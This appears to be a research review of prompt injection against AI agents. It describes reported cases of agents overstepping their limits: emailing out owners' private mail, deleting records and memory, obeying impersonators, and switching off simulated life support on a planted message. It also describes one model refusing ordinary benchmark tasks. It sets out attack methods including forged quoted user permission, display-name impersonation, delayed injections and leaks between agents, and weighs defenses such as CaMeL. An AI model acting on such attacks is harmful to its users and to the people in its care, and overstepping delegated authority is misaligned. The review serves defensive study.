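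The figures for Gemini and Nemotron, Nvidia's open model, come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which also reports that Anthropic's models came close behind Gemini's. Gray Swan ran the tests rather than a developer, which removes one reason to doubt the figures. But Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers in December 2026 to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, so these rates may not be comparable with the older ones either.

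Results showing no successful attacks need similar care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, a model that fails 2 percent of the time would still have about a 7 percent chance of passing all 129. Opus 4.6 also resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen.

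### Contests and attackers who move second

Defenders usually test a defense on attacks that existed before it, then publish the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) instead had automated attackers and human testers tailor their attacks to each published defense it examined, covering both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Both groups defeated defenses that had near-perfect benchmark scores. Those scores were accurate for the attacks in the benchmarks, but a real attacker can study the defense first.

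Public contests apply the same pressure to commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest contest of that year, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. On a selected set of attacks, the success rate against most models approached 100 percent within ten queries.

Indirect attacks, which arrive through content such as documents, succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, while direct attacks from users succeeded 5.7 percent of the time. For prohibited actions the gap was wider, at 36.8 against 4.2 percent. This is the reverse of what the instruction hierarchy should produce, since it ranks users above tool output. The two groups of attacks may have had different goals, which would account for some of the gap, but the gap also appears in OpenAI's later models. TechRepublic's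 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports more failures when attacks on GPT-5.6 arrived through tools and outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) puts that model's resistance to direct attacks higher, at 99.99 percent.

In a 2026 contest devoted to indirect injection, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 percent of the time, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Some attacks worked on each model, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Opus 4.5 was about nine times as high, 4.7 percent, on Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. The choice of attacks again makes a large difference, since a contest's average includes beginners' clumsy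 attempts, whereas a benchmark may keep only attacks that have already worked.

Some strategies in the 2026 contest worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviors and on several families of models. According to the paper, this suggests fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A supporter of the judgment view could answer that poor judgment could also explain it, since con artists reuse a few scripts on very different victims.

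The contests had grown much larger by November 2026. Gray Swan had relaunched them in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's tracker lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages for the November round, in which only 1,179 people broke any model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures cover more than prompt injection, so they don't by themselves show that agents became safer after the earlier contest.

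### Ability or training

Early evidence went against the prediction that more capable models would be harder to fool. In Zverev and colleagues' first tests, GPT-4 was worse at separating instructions from data than the older GPT-3.5, and in Cuvin and colleagues' study, larger Qwen models fell for more dark patterns than smaller ones. This is partly because an attack only succeeds if the agent is competent enough to carry it out.

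Within today's model families, the more capable models are mostly more robust. Sol was both the most capable and the most robust variant of GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's report, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injections, compared with 99.79 percent for Astra, OpenAI's flagship. Attackers' success rate against Claude browser agents without safeguards also fell across successive models, from 50.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

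None of these comparisons separates the effect of ability from the effect of training. A later model is usually more capable, but its developer has also had longer to train it against injections. Models released together are a better comparison, though nobody outside the developer knows whether each received the same training.

OpenAI's last few models help to separate the effect of training against attacks from that of greater ability. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks hardly changed, going from 20.8 to 20.0 percent. From Sol to Astra, for which OpenAI scaled up its training against GPT-Red, the rate fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Both new models were more capable than their predecessors, so greater ability can't easily explain why only Astra improved so much. Astra's safeguards may explain part of the drop.

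Retraining a single model is more informative, because its general ability stays about the same. IH-Challenge removed most of GPT-5-Mini's failures this way. PIPETTE made a model with only 4 billion parameters resist nearly all standard attacks on AgentDojo. Targeted training can evidently prevent many failures without making the model more capable.

Greater ability without enough of this training seems to give little protection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another recent model, succeeded 64.7 percent of the time on Gray Swan's tracker, about 28 times the rate for Gemini 4 Argon. A difference in general ability seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that the two new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which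 led the company to adjust when they refuse. Jailbreaks involve users who want forbidden output, but the result shows that a stronger model isn't automatically better at resisting manipulation.

Another way to isolate the effect of ability would be to vary how long a single model reasons, but the results so far are mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, protected by their gates, was easier to attack when it reasoned less. Opus 4.8 with safeguards was slightly safer with reasoning off (0 percent) than with it on (0.5 percent), but the difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. A proper test would train several sizes of one model on the same examples and give attackers equal time to adapt to each.

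The attacks that still work suggest a limit to what this training has taught models. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned at the tracker's launch that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A model that makes this mistake has misread where the passage came from. Knowing exactly what its user had delegated would help only if the request went beyond that.

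## What still goes wrong when the source is known

Suppose every passage an assistant reads were labelled with its true author, nobody could forge the label, and the model never mistook one author for another. Existing defenses guarantee much less. *SecPO* (2026), a method for training models to resist injections, assumes only that an outsider's text can't escape the role the software gives it, and accepts that the text can still imitate other roles.

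Perfect labels would stop forged reasoning, fake system messages, and the outsider who uses a colleague's name in the refund email. Attacks that don't depend on misrepresenting the author would still be possible. For example, a sender could ask for more than the user has delegated, or lie under his own name. The judgment view predicts many such attacks. Nobody has built perfect labels, but in several experiments the author of a message was clear, and we can sort the failures by whether a true label would have prevented them.

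### One clause apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails addressed to the user of an assistant that can send mail. The emails in each pair differ in a single clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a supplier agreement. One version claims that company rules have already authorized the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgments, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Both versions mention the assistant, so that word doesn't distinguish the false claim, and neither uses the typical wording of an injection.

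They first ran all 8,400 emails through two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for detecting injections, and measured each version's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random email with the false claim as more suspicious than a random email without it. A perfect filter scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The older version scored 0.43 and the newer one 0.59.

These filters check for hostile wording, and the emails have none. A filter trained on these pairs could probably learn to detect phrases that assert permission, but it would flag genuine permission too.

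The assistants had the user's request. In half the tests the user asked only for something like a summary, and in the other half she asked for replies. The table shows how often two models sent a reply.

| Model | Summary only, no claim | Summary only, false claim | Replies requested, no claim | Replies requested, with claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
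| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

An assistant that kept to the user's request would have sent nothing in the cases shown in the first two columns. The false claim of permission added only about 4 percentage points to Llama's rate and 3 to SecAlign's. Most of the wrong replies would have been sent without it, so the models' main mistake was about what the user had asked them to do. However, even the emails without the claim asked the user for something, so we can't tell whether the models would have answered an email that asked for nothing.

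### SecAlign and its instructions

SecAlign did worse than the Llama model it was built from, even though its developers had trained it to keep instructions and data apart. This seems to count against the channel view. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have covered only obvious injection patterns. Or the developers may have assumed that outside text should never lead to action, which would conflict with a system prompt that allowed some actions.

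The tested models may have been judged against a stricter rule than the one in their system prompt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated the emails and the expected answers for an assistant that does only what its user explicitly asks. But they instructed the tested models to send mail without asking the user whenever that was appropriate, and listed common communication norms among the things that make sending appropriate. Under that rule, acknowledging a contract isn't clearly wrong. This may explain why even Llama sent so many replies, but it doesn't by itself explain the gap between the two models, since both had the same prompt.

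The position of the emails in the input could explain the gap. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes training this version of SecAlign on injections in varying positions, with the model's own replies as the good and bad answers. The model is designed to receive untrusted text under a separate role called "input". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't state which role carried the emails. If they put the emails in the user's message, SecAlign received them as trusted text, and the test didn't measure the separation of trusted and untrusted text.

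Layout can change such results a great deal. When Shilov and colleagues added a reminder of the user's task to one test, the success rate of simple injections against the undefended Llama fell from 46 to 10 percent. They also found that one layout put the tool descriptions under the untrusted role, which affected the model's ability to call the tools.

To use the input role, software only has to mark text that came from outside, and it knows which text a tool returned. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) objects that the role is circular, because software would have to identify hostile text before marking it. That objection has more force when a user pastes a stranger's email into her own message.

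SecAlign did resist planted commands in another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, where neither it nor Llama sent an email in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. The researchers had also told both models to report suspicious content, and Llama reported 89.8 percent of the injections while SecAlign reported 54.6 percent. Shilov and colleagues' gates had a similar drawback, since the model that attended less to outside text also warned the user less often.

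So a model can learn to ignore planted commands without learning what its user has delegated. Showing that training for separation makes delegation errors worse would require repeating the test with the stricter prompt and the emails in the input role.

Source labels also have to stay attached to text in later turns. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the same version of SecAlign with injections that stay inactive until a later, harmless message from the user triggers them. Immediate injections never succeeded, but 11.8 percent of the delayed ones did. By then, the planted text had become part of the conversation history. A perfect label would stay attached to it there, and also when an agent summarizes the text or saves it to memory. These failures therefore support the channel view.

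### A forged message from the user

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's highest success rate, 96.7 percent, comes from an adaptive attack in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both attacker and target. One copy wrote emails to make the other send a reply that its user hadn't authorized. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three series of up to 15 rounds, and a judging model gave it feedback after every failure. A scenario counted as a success if any series produced an unauthorized reply. The original, unrevised emails succeeded 0.67 percent of the time.

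The most common strategy depended on a false source, so this is weaker evidence for the judgment view than it might seem. The attacker invented an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission, and quoted it below the sender's own text. In one run, the original email claimed that a man in compliance had cleared the assistant to reply. Claude told the user that it had no such permission from her and did nothing. It later rejected one forged permission as too vague to cover a formal audit record, but acted on the next, telling her that she had made the arrangement herself. Claude judged reasonably what a permission covered, but it mistook the attacker's forgery for the user's own message.

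A true label on the quoted passage would have exposed the forgery by showing that the sender wrote it. A label on the whole email would have helped less, since genuine threads also contain messages from the user. A human assistant would probably have checked with the user, but this assistant's instructions discouraged it from asking when sending seemed appropriate.

In a second version of the attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker to use only arguments and never to invent permission. These attacks rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but reached a 79.0 percent success rate against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as an illustration, because the attacker didn't always follow the rules. In one run where it did, a conference organizer wrote that the user was in meetings all day and that confirming his place on a panel was a normal job for an assistant.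 The assistant confirmed it, though the user had asked only for a summary. Labeling the email's source correctly would not have prevented this, because the email really was from the organizer.

### When nobody forges anything

Two further experiments had no attacker. One used 300 workplace conversations in which the user lets a colleague direct the assistant in one kind of task, and the colleague then asks for something else. For example, an accounting director tells the assistant to pull standard reports for a colleague, who later asks the assistant to approve a travel expense.

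The other used 100 email threads in which a colleague makes two requests at once, one that the user has delegated and one that involves writing to an outsider without the user's approval. In one thread, a paralegal asks the assistant to update a case file and to tell an outside law firm that a contract clause is acceptable.

The table shows how often each model did something its user hadn't authorized. The first row covers the attack emails with forged permission. The attacker developed them against Claude, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then sent the best ones unchanged to the other models.

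| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with forged permission | 96.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Request outside the delegation, no earlier dealings | 29.9% | 36.2% | not tested | 32.2% |
| The same, after one to ten permitted requests | 7.0% | 24.5% | not tested | 24.2% |
| Unapproved request beside an approved one | 6% | 34% | 65% | not tested |
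| The same, after the user stated the limit | 0% | 0% | 12% | not tested |

Accurate source labels wouldn't have prevented the failures in the last four rows, because nobody disguised who was asking. The models misjudged how far the user's permission extended, and they made fewer errors when they had better evidence of it. Seeing earlier permitted requests cut Claude's error rate by about three quarters and the other models' by a quarter to a third. In the email threads, one sentence from the user about outside communication eliminated the errors in two of the three models. These results fit the judgment view, though they also suggest that vague delegation was partly at fault.

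Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one conversation, the user lets a colleague create tasks and update their status. The test counts it as an error if the assistant marks a task as high priority at her request, though many human assistants would do the same.

The balance between the two failures differs by model. Claude almost always accepted forged permission but rarely extended permission for one request to another. GPT-5.2 often failed both ways. We can't compare the rates directly, because the forgeries had been revised many times while the other requests were ordinary messages. Still, a single diagnosis may not fit every model. All four models also now have successors.

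### Agents that served strangers

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents in less controlled conditions. They gave the agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

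Nine of the published cases turn on whom an agent obeyed. In six of them, the person asking didn't pretend to be the owner.

| Who was behind the request | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Someone who was openly not the owner (six cases) | Gave out private emails in two cases; disabled an email client to protect a stranger's secret; exchanged messages for at least nine days; let attachments overload a mail server; deleted records and agreed to leave the server after a researcher exploited a real privacy violation |
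| Someone using the owner's name (two cases) | Deleted memory and settings and gave away administrative access; emailed a defamatory warning to all contacts |
| An outsider who edited a document the agent had adopted as its rules (one case) | Tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server |

In one of the first six cases, a researcher claimed to have an urgent problem and asked the agent Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later the text of nine unrelated emails. In another case, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. Accurate source labels would have made no difference in either case, because neither requester claimed to be the owner.

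Impersonation, by contrast, exploits a failure to identify the source. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused. But in a new private channel, Ash relied on the name and obeyed. Checking the permanent ID in every channel would have stopped the attack.

The edited document is harder to classify. Ash had written it with an outsider and kept a link to it in memory, and the outsider could still change the text. A label on each edit would have shown who made it, but Ash had already made the mistake of letting a document that someone else could change govern its behavior.

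The agents seem to have judged requests mainly by whether they looked like attacks, not by whether the person asking was entitled to make them. They rejected instructions hidden in encoded text or images, more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags and similar tricks, and a request to forge an email's sender. But when the same researcher made the same file request to two agents running on the same Claude model, one refused and the other complied.

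Shapira and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the agents lack what they call a stakeholder model, a reliable idea of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. The second is that instructions and data both reach the model as tokens, which they consider to make prompt injection a structural feature. The lack of a stakeholder model explains the six open cases better. The researcher requested the emails in a chat message that he intended as an instruction, so Ash's error was following an instruction from the wrong person rather than mistaking data for a command.

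The six-to-two split doesn't measure how common each problem is, since the study looked for examples of failure and didn't estimate rates. Defenders of the channel view can point out that anyone who could write to these agents could give them orders, and that a command channel reserved for owners would have blocked all six open requests. But it would also have stopped the agents from helping their owners' colleagues unless the owners approved each request.

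### Turning off life support

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, changed the label on a message but not its text. His agents ran the life-support systems of a simulated lunar habitat and were instructed to keep its four crew members alive. He recorded 893 episodes, of which 720 passed technical checks. These covered ten model versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

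An episode lasted up to 24 shifts. From the seventh shift on, the attacker added a message to the agent's telemetry claiming that keeping the crew alive wasn't the agent's job, for example because the mission was only a rehearsal or another station had taken over. The attacker couldn't falsify the sensor readings, so the agent could see the air getting worse, and it could switch the equipment back on.

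Agents turned off life-support equipment in 90 episodes of the lethal attack, and the whole crew died in 30 of them. In 70 of the 90, the agents turned equipment off before the message had named any, so most of the agents that complied had worked out the harmful action themselves. A filter that searched the message for planted commands would have found none before most of the shutdowns.

Whether the models shut down life support depended heavily on how the system prompt described the channel. When it described the channel as the agent's own commission, Grok 4.6 shut down life support in all 15 episodes and GPT-5.6 Luna in all 16. When it described the text as unverified and explicitly not an order, Grok did so in none of its 15 episodes and Luna in 4 of 17.

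This is good evidence for labelling, but the label stated both who wrote the text and that the text had no authority. An agent would otherwise need good judgment to work out that the text had no authority. Luna's four failures show that even an explicit warning wasn't always enough.

Some newer models resisted without the warning. When the prompt described the channel as their commission, GPT-6 models shut down life support in 1 of 33 episodes, compared with 16 of 17 for GPT-5.6 models given the same prompt and scenario. Grok 4.7 still did so in all 6 of its episodes. Habdank didn't adapt the message to the newer models, and he warns that a different one might work on GPT-6.

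The simulation makes the agents' choices harder to interpret. The claim that the habitat was a rehearsal was partly true, since no real people were in danger. In 54 of 72 episodes, Grok 4.7's recorded reasoning mentioned a simulation before the message arrived. But these mentions didn't predict what it did. They appeared in five of the six episodes with the commission label and in five of the six where the prompt described the message as coming from a peer. Life support ended up off in all six commission episodes, while Grok turned nothing off in the peer episodes.

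The claim that another station had taken over was false, and the agent could have checked it against the readings, which would have shown that station's actions. The agent judged the evidence poorly when it accepted the claim despite those readings. Habdank selected messages that had worked during development, mainly against Grok, so his rates don't show how often such an attack would succeed in general.

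### What a strict channel would cost

Defenders of the channel view have a strong reply to all these results. If outside text could never trigger an action, whatever the model believed, the assistant that was asked for a summary wouldn't send replies, and a stranger couldn't obtain the owner's emails. The lunar agent could adjust equipment in response to sensor readings but not to an argument attached to them. Habdank also concludes that system designers should decide outside the model which channels can change a life-critical duty.

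The reply shows that strict separation would work as a defense, but not that its absence caused the failures. Taking away a gullible clerk's access to the cash would stop her from giving it to con artists without making her any less gullible.

Strict separation also blocks actions that the user wants, such as paying the emailed refund request when the department head really has approved it. In the paired emails, both models sent replies more than 97 percent of the time when the user had asked for them, and a ban on letting emails trigger replies would reduce that to zero.

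Defenders could relax the rule so that the user's instruction authorizes the payment and the email only supplies details such as the name and amount. But the assistant still has to find out whether the department head approved the refund, and an honest colleague has to wait while it checks.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the cost of checking. In the earlier example with one false claim in a hundred, paying every claim cost the employer an average of $2 per claim, and blocking every claim cost $4.95. If the department head can confirm each claim reliably for $1 of her time, checking them all is cheaper than either. If each confirmation costs $3, the employer would lose less by paying every claim and accepting some fraud, and a perfect label on the email wouldn't change either result.

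## Controls outside the model, which both views recommend

Supporters of both views want ordinary software to limit what a model can do after someone fools it. On the channel view, this software supplies the separation that the model lacks. On the judgment view, it works like spending caps and second signatures for human staff. OpenAI and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre explain the problem differently, but both recommend such limits. Bruce Schneier, who has argued for each diagnosis, wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that one such design seemed to be an important advance.

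### One model reads and another acts

When Willison (2023) wrote *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the best available defense was to make the user approve every risky action. He expected users to tire of this and click "OK" as fast as possible, so he divided the assistant's work between two models instead. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never reads text from outsiders. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them and stores it under names such as VAR1.

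If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the work proceeds in four steps:

1. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names, so a command in the email never reaches a model that could carry it out. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. An attacker might cause a wrong choice but couldn't send the privileged model their own text.

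Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". Such assistants are harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, including a stranger's text that she has pasted into her request.

### CaMeL's plan and tags

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues found another gap and designed CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says his address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model reads the notes, and an attacker who can edit them can make it return a different address.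 The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python before any model reads outside text. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Anything calculated from that value gets the same tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might, for example, allow the assistant to send email only to trusted addresses. Bob's address came from the notes, so unless it is already on a trusted list, the software asks the user before sending.

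*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) mathematically compares plans with and without tags. In both cases, an injection can't add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. Without tags, the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Adding tags and a policy check prevents the plan from sending that reply, however the quarantined model behaves.

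### The refund email under CaMeL

Suppose the user has told her assistant to process the morning's approved refunds. A privileged model that knows only this request might write the following plan:

```
for email in get_emails("this morning"):
    claim = quarantined_model("Find payee, amount, approved or not", email)
    if claim.approved:
        pay_refund(claim.payee, claim.amount)
```

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an outsider, the assistant does not forward it, because the plan has no step for forwarding mail. If the user had asked only for a summary, the plan would have no payment step either. This protection holds even if the quarantined model fully complies with such an email. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only a plan determined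 by the user's request and other trusted information.

An attacker can still change the payee, the amount and the answer about approval, because all three come from the email. The attacker could do this with a hidden command to the quarantined model or with an ordinary lie. A false "yes" makes the program take the branch that pays, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. Their definition of control-flow integrity allows it because the branch was already in the plan.

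Before the payment, the interpreter can use the tags to identify the approval as coming from an email, and the policy determines whether an emailed approval is sufficient. The table compares the plan alone with a policy that accepts only approvals the department head has entered in the expenses system.

| Circumstance | Plan alone | Plan with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked only for a summary | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
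| The user asked for approved refunds, and the approval is real | Pays | Pays once the approval is in the system |
| The colleague made the approval up | Pays | Pays nothing |
| An outsider used the colleague's name | Pays | Pays nothing |

The policy stops both false claims without anyone having to detect the lie, but it also makes the honest colleague wait for the department head. The payee and the amount must also come from the expenses system, or an outsider could have a genuine refund paid into his own account.

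### What the protection costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, three times each, with its policy checks off and on. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also tracks the source of every value. The last column totals the attacked runs that finished on both models.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
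|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

The policy checks prevented CaMeL from completing nearly half of the tasks it otherwise completed, and they stopped only a handful of attacks. The plan had already blocked most attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task. The benchmark is a weak test of the checks because its attacks are mostly commands addressed to an ordinary agent, while the checks mainly guard against altered data. With only 16 tasks, each completion rate also has a margin of error of about 20 points.

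Two of CaMeL's five failures came from a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, so the program could do whatever the file required. CaMeL kept instructions and data apart as designed, but the request was so broad that the separation did not protect the user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the downside of using the plan alone, without policies, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested CaMeL in each agent separately. They also tested multi-CaMeL, their extension that protects messages between agents.

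| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |

Running CaMeL in each agent cut the attack success rate to at most 0.5 percent, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the loss of performance is modest for the strongest models. That is a little generous, since GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points with multi-CaMeL. Fable's figures are low partly because it refused more than half of the ordinary tasks, possibly having recognised the benchmark. Without those tasks, its completion rate fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent.

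On this benchmark, the protection reduced task completion most for the models that were most vulnerable to the attacks. GPT-4.1 completed over two thirds fewer tasks with it. GPT-5.5 lost far fewer, but none of the attacks had worked on it even without the protection. The protection may still help GPT-5.5, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive ones could succeed.

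Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a tool's reply shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can take only the branches it anticipated. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the rest of the plan ran without anyone noticing.

### Cheaper successors

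Several designs from 2026 try to recover some of the lost tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) lets the agent choose its next step after each tool reply, as ordinary agents do, and checks its actions outside the model. On AgentDojo, SecureClaw completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while a few succeeded against SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their test.

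*Kaer* (2026) lets the planner make a new plan when a step fails, but describes the failure only in fixed phrases. When the researchers allowed free text in these reports, attacks through them worked better than attacks through ordinary data. But the fixed phrases leave out useful details, such as where the missing information is. Kaer also failed a task in which every step reported success but the plan had left out some of the sources. Adding a language model to check the results of successful steps raised Kaer's completion rate to that of a rival system, though it brought back some reliance on a model's judgment.

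*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies advance planning to agents that operate a computer through its screen, although they seem a poor fit for it because the screen's contents can't be known beforehand. Its planner writes branches for the possibilities, and a quarantined model answers yes-or-no questions about the screen, such as whether it shows a login page. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the plan before running it, so that an agent can avoid starting work on a plan that breaks the rules.

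### Gaps between the protected parts

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when agents work together. In their test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants over Slack, a messaging service. The database of applicants contained a planted command. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the entire message as its user's request. That agent added an email to its plan and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

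They call this boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL prevents it by sending the request and the data separately, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. The source label has to stay attached to the text, as with the injections that stayed inactive until a later turn.

Mistakes in the interpreter can remove labels too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into text. A program can also reveal a secret through the branch it doesn't take. Suppose it sets a variable to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues provide a computer-checked proof that their own interpreter prevents this kind of leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL*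 (2025) lists further gaps, including CaMeL's trust in the user's first prompt.

### Limits on what a fooled model can do

Many products still let one model read outside text and use tools, and their developers try to limit the damage the model's actions can do. OpenAI looks for sources, which are any ways to influence the agent, such as a web page, and sinks, which are abilities that become dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to someone else. An attack needs both, so developers can leave the source open and guard the sink.

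Most attacks that OpenAI sees on ChatGPT try to send private information from a conversation to an outsider. Opening a link can be enough, because a web address can contain data that the site's owner can then read in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a separate program, with no access to users' conversations, collects addresses from the public web. The agent may open these automatically, since an address that already existed is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the software has the agent try something else or shows the user a warning. OpenAI chose not to rely on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect visitors to a hostile one, and because such a list could cause frequent false alarms, which teach people to click through warnings.

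The safeguard protects only against data leaks through the URL, so a page that passes the check can still mislead the agent. OpenAI doesn't report how many leaks the check has stopped. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI introduced a first version in December 2023, but its macOS and iOS apps lacked it, and the site's author found ways around it elsewhere.

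Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a whole agent. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy text;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these in a session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. An assistant that reads strangers' emails, has access to the expenses system and can pay refunds has all three. Its developer could let it prepare refunds for the user to submit, or restrict it to mail from known senders. The second option would keep out a stranger but not a dishonest colleague. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer.

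A spending cap limits the loss even if every other protection fails. If the expenses system pays at most $500 a day at the assistant's request, an attacker who fools the assistant every time can take no more than that. A cap on each refund would be weaker, because the attacker could send many small claims. OpenAI recommends capped refunds without measuring their effect, and Meta gives no measurements for its rule either. We can calculate the maximum daily loss under a cap, but not how many honest refunds it would delay.

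### Confirmations that people approve by habit

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both ask the user when the software can't decide, but the evidence suggests that users are a weak safeguard. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions step by step were asked about 238 actions that went beyond what the task required, and they allowed 96 of them, or 40.3 percent. If users did equally badly during an attack, and one attack in a hundred succeeded against the model, confirmations would reduce the successes to about four in a thousand. That would help, but much less than a rule that blocks the action.

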